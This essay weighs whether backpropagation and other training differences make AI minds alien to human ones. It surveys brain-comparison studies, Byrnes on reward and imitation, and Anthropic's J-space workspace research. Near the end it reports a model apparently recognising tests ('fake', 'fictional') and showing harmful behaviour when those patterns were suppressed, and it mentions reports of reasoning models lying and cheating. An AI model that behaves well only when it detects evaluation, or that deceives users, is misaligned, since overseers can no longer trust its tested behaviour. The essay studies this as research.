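The advantage of untrained networks turned out to depend on the size of the test pictures. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), networks that had trained on images 32 pixels wide processed the 720 photographs at six sizes. The smallest and largest gave these matches with V1, shown beside the accuracies from the first study:

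| Network | Accuracy on new images | Match with V1 at 32 pixels | Match with V1 at 224 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | 0.045 | 0.053 |

At 32 pixels, a network trained with backpropagation and an untrained network matched V1 equally well. The four trained networks rank in the same order on V1 match as on accuracy, so any difference between the rules could come from how well each network learned its task.

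Leutenegger could not fully explain the effect of picture size. Two larger networks trained on 224-pixel pictures also matched V1 best at low resolution, so a mismatch between the training and test sizes isn't enough to explain it. Extra detail in the larger pictures doesn't explain it either. When Leutenegger removed that detail by shrinking the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again, the untrained networks' lead at 224 pixels grew slightly, from 0.030 to 0.035.

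All these scores are very low. The average brightness of each photograph, a single number, scored 0.054, about the same as the best network. Comparing each person's brain activity with the average of the other two gave 0.051, so the scans contained little consistent information for the networks to match.

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced most of the untrained networks' advantage to how the original analysis scaled the data. Suppose three points in the brain normally respond at levels of 21, 11 and 1. One picture produces responses of 22, 11 and 0, and another produces 20, 11 and 2. The correlation between these responses is 1, so the pictures seem to have identical effects. If we subtract each point's usual level, the responses become 1, 0 and −1 for the first picture and −1, 0 and 1 for the second. The correlation is now −1, so the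 effects seem to be opposites. Representational similarity analysis can therefore give very different results depending on whether the researcher removes the pattern that all the pictures share.

Removing the shared pattern from the brain scans cut the untrained networks' lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats a comparison with many combinations of analysis choices, such as how to scale the network's units, how to scale the brain responses and how to measure the difference between two patterns. Of 28 distinct analyses, 5 clearly favoured the untrained networks, 9 clearly favoured backpropagation, and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the analyses also gave clear results in opposite directions for four of six larger, standard image networks.

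A second set of scans, from eight people, supported the explanation. None of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained networks when the data were scaled as the dataset's creators recommend. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained networks would gain an advantage if the shared pattern stayed in the data, and they did in all eight people. Their advantage at V1 therefore seems to come mainly from the analysis and not from anything brain-like about random weights.

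Another way to compare networks with brains is to fit a weighted sum of a network's activities to each point in the scan, then test how well it predicts responses to new pictures. By this method, networks trained with backpropagation predicted responses better than untrained networks and networks trained with any of the three other rules. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks did, and the networks' accuracies were as unequal as before. The result is therefore weak evidence that backpropagation is more brain-like than local rules.

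The results are slightly more consistent in the lateral occipital complex, an object-responsive area further along the visual pathway. Backpropagation scored higher than no training in all 36 versions of the analysis (some of which are mathematically equivalent), and clearly higher in 20 of them. In the first study, predictive coding and spike timing also scored higher than no training there, and no learning rule clearly beat another. This suggests that training affects the scores in that area, but they were all below 0.01, so the study could have missed a substantial difference between the rules.

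### Performance on new examples

Two networks with similar representations may still behave differently when conditions change. In 2022, Yuhan Helena Liu, Guillaume Lajoie and colleagues reported in *Beyond accuracy* that networks trained with approximate rules such as e-prop did worse on new examples and varied more from run to run than networks trained by backpropagation through time.

The explanation depends on the shape of the error landscape. Gradient descent can't settle in a very narrow valley, because each step overshoots the bottom. Suppose the loss near the bottom is ½kw², where w is the distance from the bottom and k measures how sharply the valley curves. A step with a learning rate of η changes w to:

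(1 − ηk) · w

With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks only if k is below 20. An approximate rule that takes steps half as long in this direction can settle in any valley where k is below 40, so it is more likely to end up in a narrow one.

Narrow valleys are a problem because new data shifts the landscape a little. If the bottom moves by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 when k is 20 and by 0.2 when k is 40. This account fits a result from the later monkey study. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with e-prop were more like those trained with backpropagation through time when backpropagation through time used a lower learning rate.

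However, curvature is an imperfect guide to how a network will handle new examples. In the two-weight chain, doubling w1 and halving w2 changes the curvature but none of the outputs. Judging by the simple valley, e-prop could also make up some of the difference with a higher learning rate. Liu, Lajoie and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the rule can affect performance on new examples, but the effect may vary with the network and the learning rate.

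### Maps in the hippocampus

Some researchers have found much larger differences between gradient-trained networks and brains. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons while mice learned to find rewards on two virtual tracks. The tracks looked almost the same but had rewards in different places. At first, the neurons responded similarly to matching places on the two tracks. With training, the responses became almost unrelated, as if the mice were treating similar-looking places as different situations.

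In their preprint, Sun and colleagues reported that a recurrent network with a Hebbian rule could reproduce core aspects of this change. Two kinds of network trained by gradient descent, long short-term memory networks and transformers, did not naturally do so. The Hebbian network also had a different architecture from the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of the architecture.

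The final version, which *Nature* published in 2025, still reports that standard artificial networks did not naturally capture the change, but it emphasises the model that did, a statistical model called a clone-structured causal graph. This model reproduced both the final activity in the mice and the sequence of changes that led to it. It can represent one sight as several hidden situations, depending on what came before. If that ability made the difference, the crucial factor was the model's structure, and a gradient-trained network with a similar structure might also behave like the mice.

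### Evolved pictures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a striking example, in artificial networks, of different representations behind the same behaviour. It studies small networks that draw pictures by taking the position of each pixel and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and the software produced new variations of the networks behind them. Over many generations, this produced recognisable pictures such as a skull and a butterfly.

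The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture to draw the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the skull. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because it mixes information that should be separate.

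These networks are good evidence that matching outputs don't guarantee matching representations. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the learning rule, because the two groups of networks also had different objectives and histories. The gradient-trained networks were trained to copy one finished picture. The evolved networks went through a long series of simpler pictures that people found interesting, and nobody set out to produce the final one. People may have favoured networks that were easy to vary in meaningful ways, such as by changing a whole face at once.

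People develop more like the evolved networks in one respect, because children master simple skills before combining them into harder ones. But the comparison doesn't show that backpropagation itself makes networks represent things differently from brains. If gradient descent causes tangled representations regardless of what a network learns first, a brain that closely approximated gradient descent would probably have them too. If the cause is training on a single finished target, engineers could keep backpropagation and avoid the problem by changing what they train networks to do.

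## How much the learning rule should count in comparing human and artificial minds

Even if different learning rules reliably led to different cognition, the argument for alienness would still depend on its last premise, that the difference is large enough to call alien. A natural way to judge its size is to compare it with the difference between two people. If two people give the same answer to 90% of a set of questions, a model that agrees with each of them on 88% is hardly alien in that respect, but one that agrees on 40% might be. A system could also have concepts similar to people's but very different motives, so each needs its own measurement, and the learning rule is only indirect evidence about either.

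### Weighing a difference as evidence

A fact supports a hypothesis only if the fact is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood if alien / likelihood if not alien)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks an artificial system is as likely to be alien as not, and then learns that its learning rule differs from the brain's. They would expect this difference in 90% of alien systems and 70% of the others. If half of 1,000 systems were alien, 450 alien systems and 350 others would have a learning rule unlike the brain's. The probability that the system is alien therefore rises from 50% to 450/800, or about 56%.

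The shift is small because unbrainlike learning rules are common among both alien and human-like systems. Engineers choose backpropagation because it works well and suits their chips, and they would choose it whether or not the resulting system thought like a person. The learning rule would count heavily only if human-like systems very rarely came from unbrainlike rules. If 10% of the systems that aren't alien came from such rules, instead of 70%, the probability that a system trained this way is alien would rise to 90%. The experiments that trained networks with different rules don't justify a figure as low as 10%, since e-prop and backpropagation through time produced activity about equally close to that recorded in monkeys. But those networks were small, and the experiments did not test motives.

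The same test applies to the opposite argument, that a learning rule matching the brain's would be evidence against alienness. With the original numbers, 10% of alien systems and 30% of the others would have a matching rule, so discovering a match would cut the probability of alienness from 50% to 25%. A mismatch would shift the probability less, because someone using these numbers already thinks a mismatch is 80% likely.

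Nobody has found that the brain's learning rule matches backpropagation. The theorems about predictive coding show only that a rule a brain might use can approximate it. Even if they raise the estimated chance of a match from 20% to 30%, the probability of alienness changes little. If that probability is 25% with a match and 56% without one, it falls from about 50% to about 47% (0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 56%).

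Other evidence can easily outweigh evidence about the learning rule. If systems that aren't alien are twice as likely as alien ones to have learned mainly from human writing, then finding out that a system did so halves the odds that it is alien. Starting from even odds, this and the mismatch in learning rules together give a probability of about 39%. It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Backpropagation, separate passes and stored activities occur together, so someone who treated them as three independent differences, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.7, would reach 68% even though the second and third add no information.

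### Where other differences might matter

A language model differs from a person in many ways besides its learning rule. The last column here is a judgement about where each difference is most likely to matter, not a measurement:

| Difference | Language model | Person | Likely to matter most for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Predict text, then earn high ratings or solve checkable problems | Unsettled, but reward plays a large part | Motives |
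| Training data | Mostly things people wrote or made | Sensation, action and other people | Concepts |
| Architecture | Activity passes forward through the layers for each piece of text | Loops keep activity going without new input | Reasoning |
| Inborn drives | None before training | Hunger, pain, curiosity, social instincts | Motives |
| Body | Usually none | One body in one place | Sense of self, motives |
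| Amount of experience | More text than anyone could read in a lifetime | One lifetime | Breadth of knowledge |
| Learning while acting | Weights usually stay fixed in use | Synapses keep changing | Long-term growth of skills and goals |
| Learning rule | Backpropagation | Several kinds of synaptic change | Unclear |

One way to weigh the learning rule against the other differences between brains and language models is to imagine swapping it. Suppose engineers trained a language model on the same text and objective, but with the brain's learning rule, whatever that is. The model would still have no body or hunger, and it would still know the world mainly through writing. Now suppose a child's synapses followed exact gradients for whatever objectives a brain has. The child would still get hungry, feel pain and want company, and would probably be much more recognisably human than the model.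 This is an untested intuition, and it assumes that both swaps would work. The second might not, because a child who needed as many examples as a language model might never learn to talk.

Biological differences also vary in how relevant they are to whether artificial minds are alien. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* lists many of them, including the brain's variety of cells, its energy use of about 20 watts, and neuromodulators that adapt its circuits to new situations over seconds to minutes. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Energy use is almost no evidence about concepts or motives, since an inefficient machine could have humanlike or alien ones. The neuron's complexity isn't much evidence either, if extra layers can perform the same computation. Neuromodulators may be more relevant, because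 they help determine what a brain is trying to do at a given moment.

### Byrnes on reward and imitation

Steven Byrnes argues in detail that the difference in motives comes from inborn drives. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that supplies its rewards. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he estimates that the learning part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

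Byrnes asks why a human's cortex learns to do things useful to a human, and a squirrel's cortex things useful to a squirrel, if both use vaguely similar learning algorithms. His main answer is that they get different rewards. In his deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

He also explains how a drive could be inborn when most of the brain starts out knowing nothing. A mouse runs away from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Its genome can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the neurons that will come to represent the shape can't be specified in advance. So the steering subsystem needs its own, cruder visual system, which can detect the shape but can't represent debt or popularity. Explicit goals such as getting out of debt arise when built-in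 drives interact with learned concepts.

Byrnes thinks a powerful learner probably needs some drives, such as curiosity, at least early on, but he doesn't think it needs the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and sympathy. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and other people well while apparently lacking some of these instincts. If he is right, human-like concepts and reasoning can exist alongside very different motives, even within one species.

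The other half of Byrnes's case is about how behaviour arises. A language model that learns to predict the next word can output its prediction, which *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A brain can't do this directly, because predicting what someone will say concerns incoming sounds, while speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat. People do copy each other, but in Byrnes's view only when they want to, for reasons that go back to reward. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they despise does.

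Byrnes concludes that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride". He therefore thinks today's models have more human-like motives than a future AI that learned as a brain does but had rewards chosen by programmers. Such an AI might see a man queueing for ice cream and learn what he wants without coming to want it itself or care about him. This is almost the reverse of the mirror argument, since making the learning more brain-like would remove the main source of human-like motives.

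Byrnes's argument is more about the objective than the learning rule. Whether synapses use exact gradients, random feedback or eligibility traces makes little difference to it.

### How much later training can change

Language models don't only imitate. Developers also reward them for answers that people like and for solving problems with checkable solutions. Byrnes illustrates why he still gives imitation most of the credit with some guessed probabilities that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof:

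| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
| --- | --- |
| Random starting weights | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings | 1% |
| After training on checkable problems | 30% |

Learning to predict text multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, while the later stages together multiply it by only 300. Counted in factors of ten, text prediction provides about 95% of the improvement. But the later stages turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds.

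The same arithmetic applies to motives. If training on human text left a model with a ruthless way of solving problems that it used one time in 1,000, a 300-fold boost would raise that to 30% of the time. The model would have learned every pattern from human text, but its mixture of patterns would be unlike any ordinary person's. Byrnes, who shares this worry, expects that rewarding models for succeeding by any means will erode the decency they acquired from people. He cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models.

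In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argues that imitation can't take an AI arbitrarily far past what people already know. To go further, an AI would have to search for actions that achieve its goals, and this kind of search is ruthless unless someone finds a way to change that. Evolution made humans less ruthless by giving them social instincts, but nobody yet knows how to write equivalent instincts into an AI's reward.

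One commenter replied that a model could become better at pursuing goals while keeping the human-like goals it had acquired through imitation. The commenter added that people invented writing and science, so a sufficiently good imitation of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, and asking whether they would build a civilisation's worth of new science. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks that only a process based on achieving goals could do this reliably, and that over centuries this process would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

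Byrnes also distinguishes imitating what someone knows from imitating how they learn. In his view, a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an area of mathematics called category theory, but it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to learn a completely different subject in the same way. If he is right, learning while acting is a more important difference than the rule that changes each connection. But the commenter's objection still applies, because human learning is also directed at goals and most humans aren't ruthless. Byrnes's argument also requires that imitation can't carry human social instincts into whatever process does the new learning, which neither side has tested.

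### Human text and hidden motives

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, like Pope and Cannell, put more weight on training data. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, in many situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. They compare suspecting these systems of hidden motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. They accept that this is possible but say it is implausible without specific evidence.

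The evidential test shows that the two sides disagree about the starting odds of alien motives. A poisoner is nearly as likely to offer cookies as a generous colleague is, so the offer hardly changes the odds. We trust the colleague because we already know from experience with other people that poisoning is very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly answer from a model is weak evidence about its motives because developers trained the model until it gave friendly answers. That is a reasonable point about the likelihoods, but it doesn't make alien motives probable to begin with. Barnett and colleagues in effect start from what we know about people, while Yudkowsky and Soares start from how many other kinds of mind are possible.

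Training on human text is a good reason to start with higher odds that a model resembles people, especially in its concepts. A model that had no concept of jealousy would predict novels badly. The case for motives is weaker, because a model can represent a jealous character well without being jealous. On Byrnes's account, imitation partly closes this gap between understanding a motive and having it, because the model produces the behaviour itself. But the internet contains the words of saints, swindlers and fictional villains, so "human-like" covers a wide range of motives. One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues noted that an AI's preferences can be dangerous without being alien in any strong sense.

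### Concepts in vision and language

Comparing networks directly with primate brains and human behavior avoids some of this guesswork. For years, image networks became more like the primate visual system as they became more accurate. They also made errors more like people's and could predict people's judgments of how similar objects were. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the likeness to primates has stopped growing or begun to fall on three measures.

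The first measure is how well weighted sums of a network's activities predict recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. The best predictions improved as networks got better at labelling photographs in ImageNet, up to an accuracy of about 70%. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best predictions were worse.

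The second measure uses recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes. The recordings show where in each picture the neurons respond most strongly. Of the hundreds of networks Linsley and colleagues tested, 111 (30%) were about as accurate as people at labelling objects, and four were more accurate. On this measure too, the match with the brain first rose with accuracy and then fell. One of the four, released in 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a network from 2019.

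For the third measure, people playing an online game highlighted the parts of a photograph that would help someone recognise the object in it. The researchers compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks accounted for much less. Some of them relied on backgrounds or even watermarks, which people mostly ignore.

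Comparisons with brains can depend heavily on how researchers analyse the data, so it helps that the three measures agree. But the measures are narrow, and they do not measure how the networks would reason about an object after recognising it. Part of the difference could also come from the task, because a watermark may help a network label photographs from the internet.

Backpropagation is unlikely to explain why the networks' vision grew more like ours for years and then less like ours, because networks like these learn by backpropagation both before and after the peak. Linsley and colleagues tested other possible explanations among the more accurate networks, including size, type of architecture and amount of training data, but none of these explained which networks matched the brain better.

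Changing the objective did make a difference. Harmonization, a method from the same group, trains a network to label photographs while also making its maps of important pixels resemble people's. The maps became more human-like, as the objective required. Harmonized networks also better predicted the responses of monkeys' neurons, and deliberately misleading changes to pictures affected them in a more human-like way. Harmonization keeps gradient-based training, so at least part of the difference between ordinary networks and primate vision doesn't come from the learning rule.

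Individual errors can reveal differences between people and networks that don't show up in overall accuracy. Ullman and colleagues found that removing a few pixels from a picture could suddenly make an object unrecognisable to people. Recognition by early image networks didn't drop as suddenly. This suggests that the networks used different features from people, although the experiment used very few pictures.

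Language research also provides some evidence of shared representations. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 preprint by the MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team, who found that different artificial networks can have activity similar to each other's and to the brain's. They call this "universality of representation". The finding suggests that quite different systems can come to encode the same material in similar ways, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be the structure of the material, a shared objective or a similarity in how the systems learn.

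A more recent study in *Nature Neuroscience*, described in IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, found that the brain seems to predict words less at the boundaries between sentences and major phrases, whereas language models keep predicting. The training objective could well explain this difference, because developers train the models to predict every next word, including at these boundaries. So models and brains could share many representations of language while using them differently.

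### Reasoning and the global workspace

The most detailed comparison of reasoning comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it, and we can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

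The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity in a given layer would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 samples of text to separate a general readiness to produce the word from effects specific to one context. They call this method the Jacobian lens and the activity it picks out the J-space. The calculation uses backpropagation to measure these effects without changing any weights.

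In one test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the lens showed that word strongly. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". To check that the J-space was special, they split the model's overall representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it:

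| Pattern swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the five likeliest answers |
| --- | --- |
| The lens pattern itself | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the concept's representation. When the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, the effect of the part outside fell to zero.

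The J-space also contained thoughts the model wasn't expressing. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the model copied the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. A concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. People have a similar problem when they try not to think of a white bear.

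Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they highlight an experiment in which the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but could still continue the passage in Spanish. This resembles the human division between information we can report and skills we use automatically.

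Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests from human psychology. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. In another test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that suppressing the J-space makes the last word harder for the model to predict when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

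The likeness is only partial. According to Dehaene and Naccache, human working memory typically holds three or four items, while the J-space can hold about 25 active words. Many of those words overlap in meaning, so they may represent around six separate ideas. In people, information enters the workspace through a sudden, self-reinforcing surge of activity known as ignition. The model's later layers settle on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence, but it isn't clear how closely this resembles ignition. The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas the model passes information forward through its layers and can carry it further only through the text it produces.

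This is good evidence for a similar division of labour in reasoning, but the evidential test limits what we can conclude from it. A shared workspace is useful to any system that reuses intermediate results. Aliens doing long multiplication might also need somewhere to keep the partial sums. If most capable minds would develop a workspace, then finding one does little to distinguish a human-like mind from an alien one. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the workspace may be a universal solution that biological and artificial systems converge on.

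The method also makes the contents look human, because the lens describes activity using words in the model's vocabulary. Its basic version can't show a concept that takes more than one token (a word or piece of a word). The lens would miss a concept that people have no word for, or show it only as a mixture of familiar ones. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and the rest could include many less familiar representations.

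The model learned by backpropagation and still formed a workspace, which is evidence against the strong claim that an unbrainlike rule always produces an unbrainlike organisation. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't train a comparable model with a local rule, so we can't tell from their results whether the learning rule affects how a workspace forms or what it contains.

### Evidence about motives

A model could have a human-like workspace and still pursue goals that no person has. The lens provides some evidence about a model's goals, because it can show what the model is considering without relying on its answers. In tests of harmful behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "panic" in the J-space when the model's answers didn't mention them. They also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model sometimes recognised that it was in a test. Suppressing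 these patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that had been absent.

This matters for the argument about the cookies because a model's good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good motives if it behaves well partly because it recognises a test. But finding the word "manipulation" in the J-space doesn't establish that a model wants to manipulate anyone, since an honest model would need the same concept to recognise manipulation in others. Changing the activity and observing the effect on behaviour is more informative than reading the words alone. Even then, leverage and panic are familiar human ideas, so finding them isn't evidence that a model's motives are alien.

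The training experiments show how much motives, or at least the behaviour we use to infer them, can change when the learning rule stays the same. The model already had a workspace after learning to predict text. Further training added the viewpoint of the assistant that users talk to. Concern for the user began to appear in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message, and "damn" appeared when it failed to suppress a thought. Dehaene and Naccache see this as an early sign of self-monitoring, which the model seemed to lack before that training.

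Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and suppressing them removed most of the improvement. So training the model to say different things changed how it behaved, even though the learning rule stayed the same.

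None of this gives a language model a person's motives. Dehaene and Naccache point out that it has no body to produce pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of its conversations. They think it probably lacks a sense of being a continuous self. People want many things, such as safety, revenge or a good reputation, partly because they expect to be around later. A model could use these concepts correctly, and reason about them much as people do, without having the same reasons to want those things.
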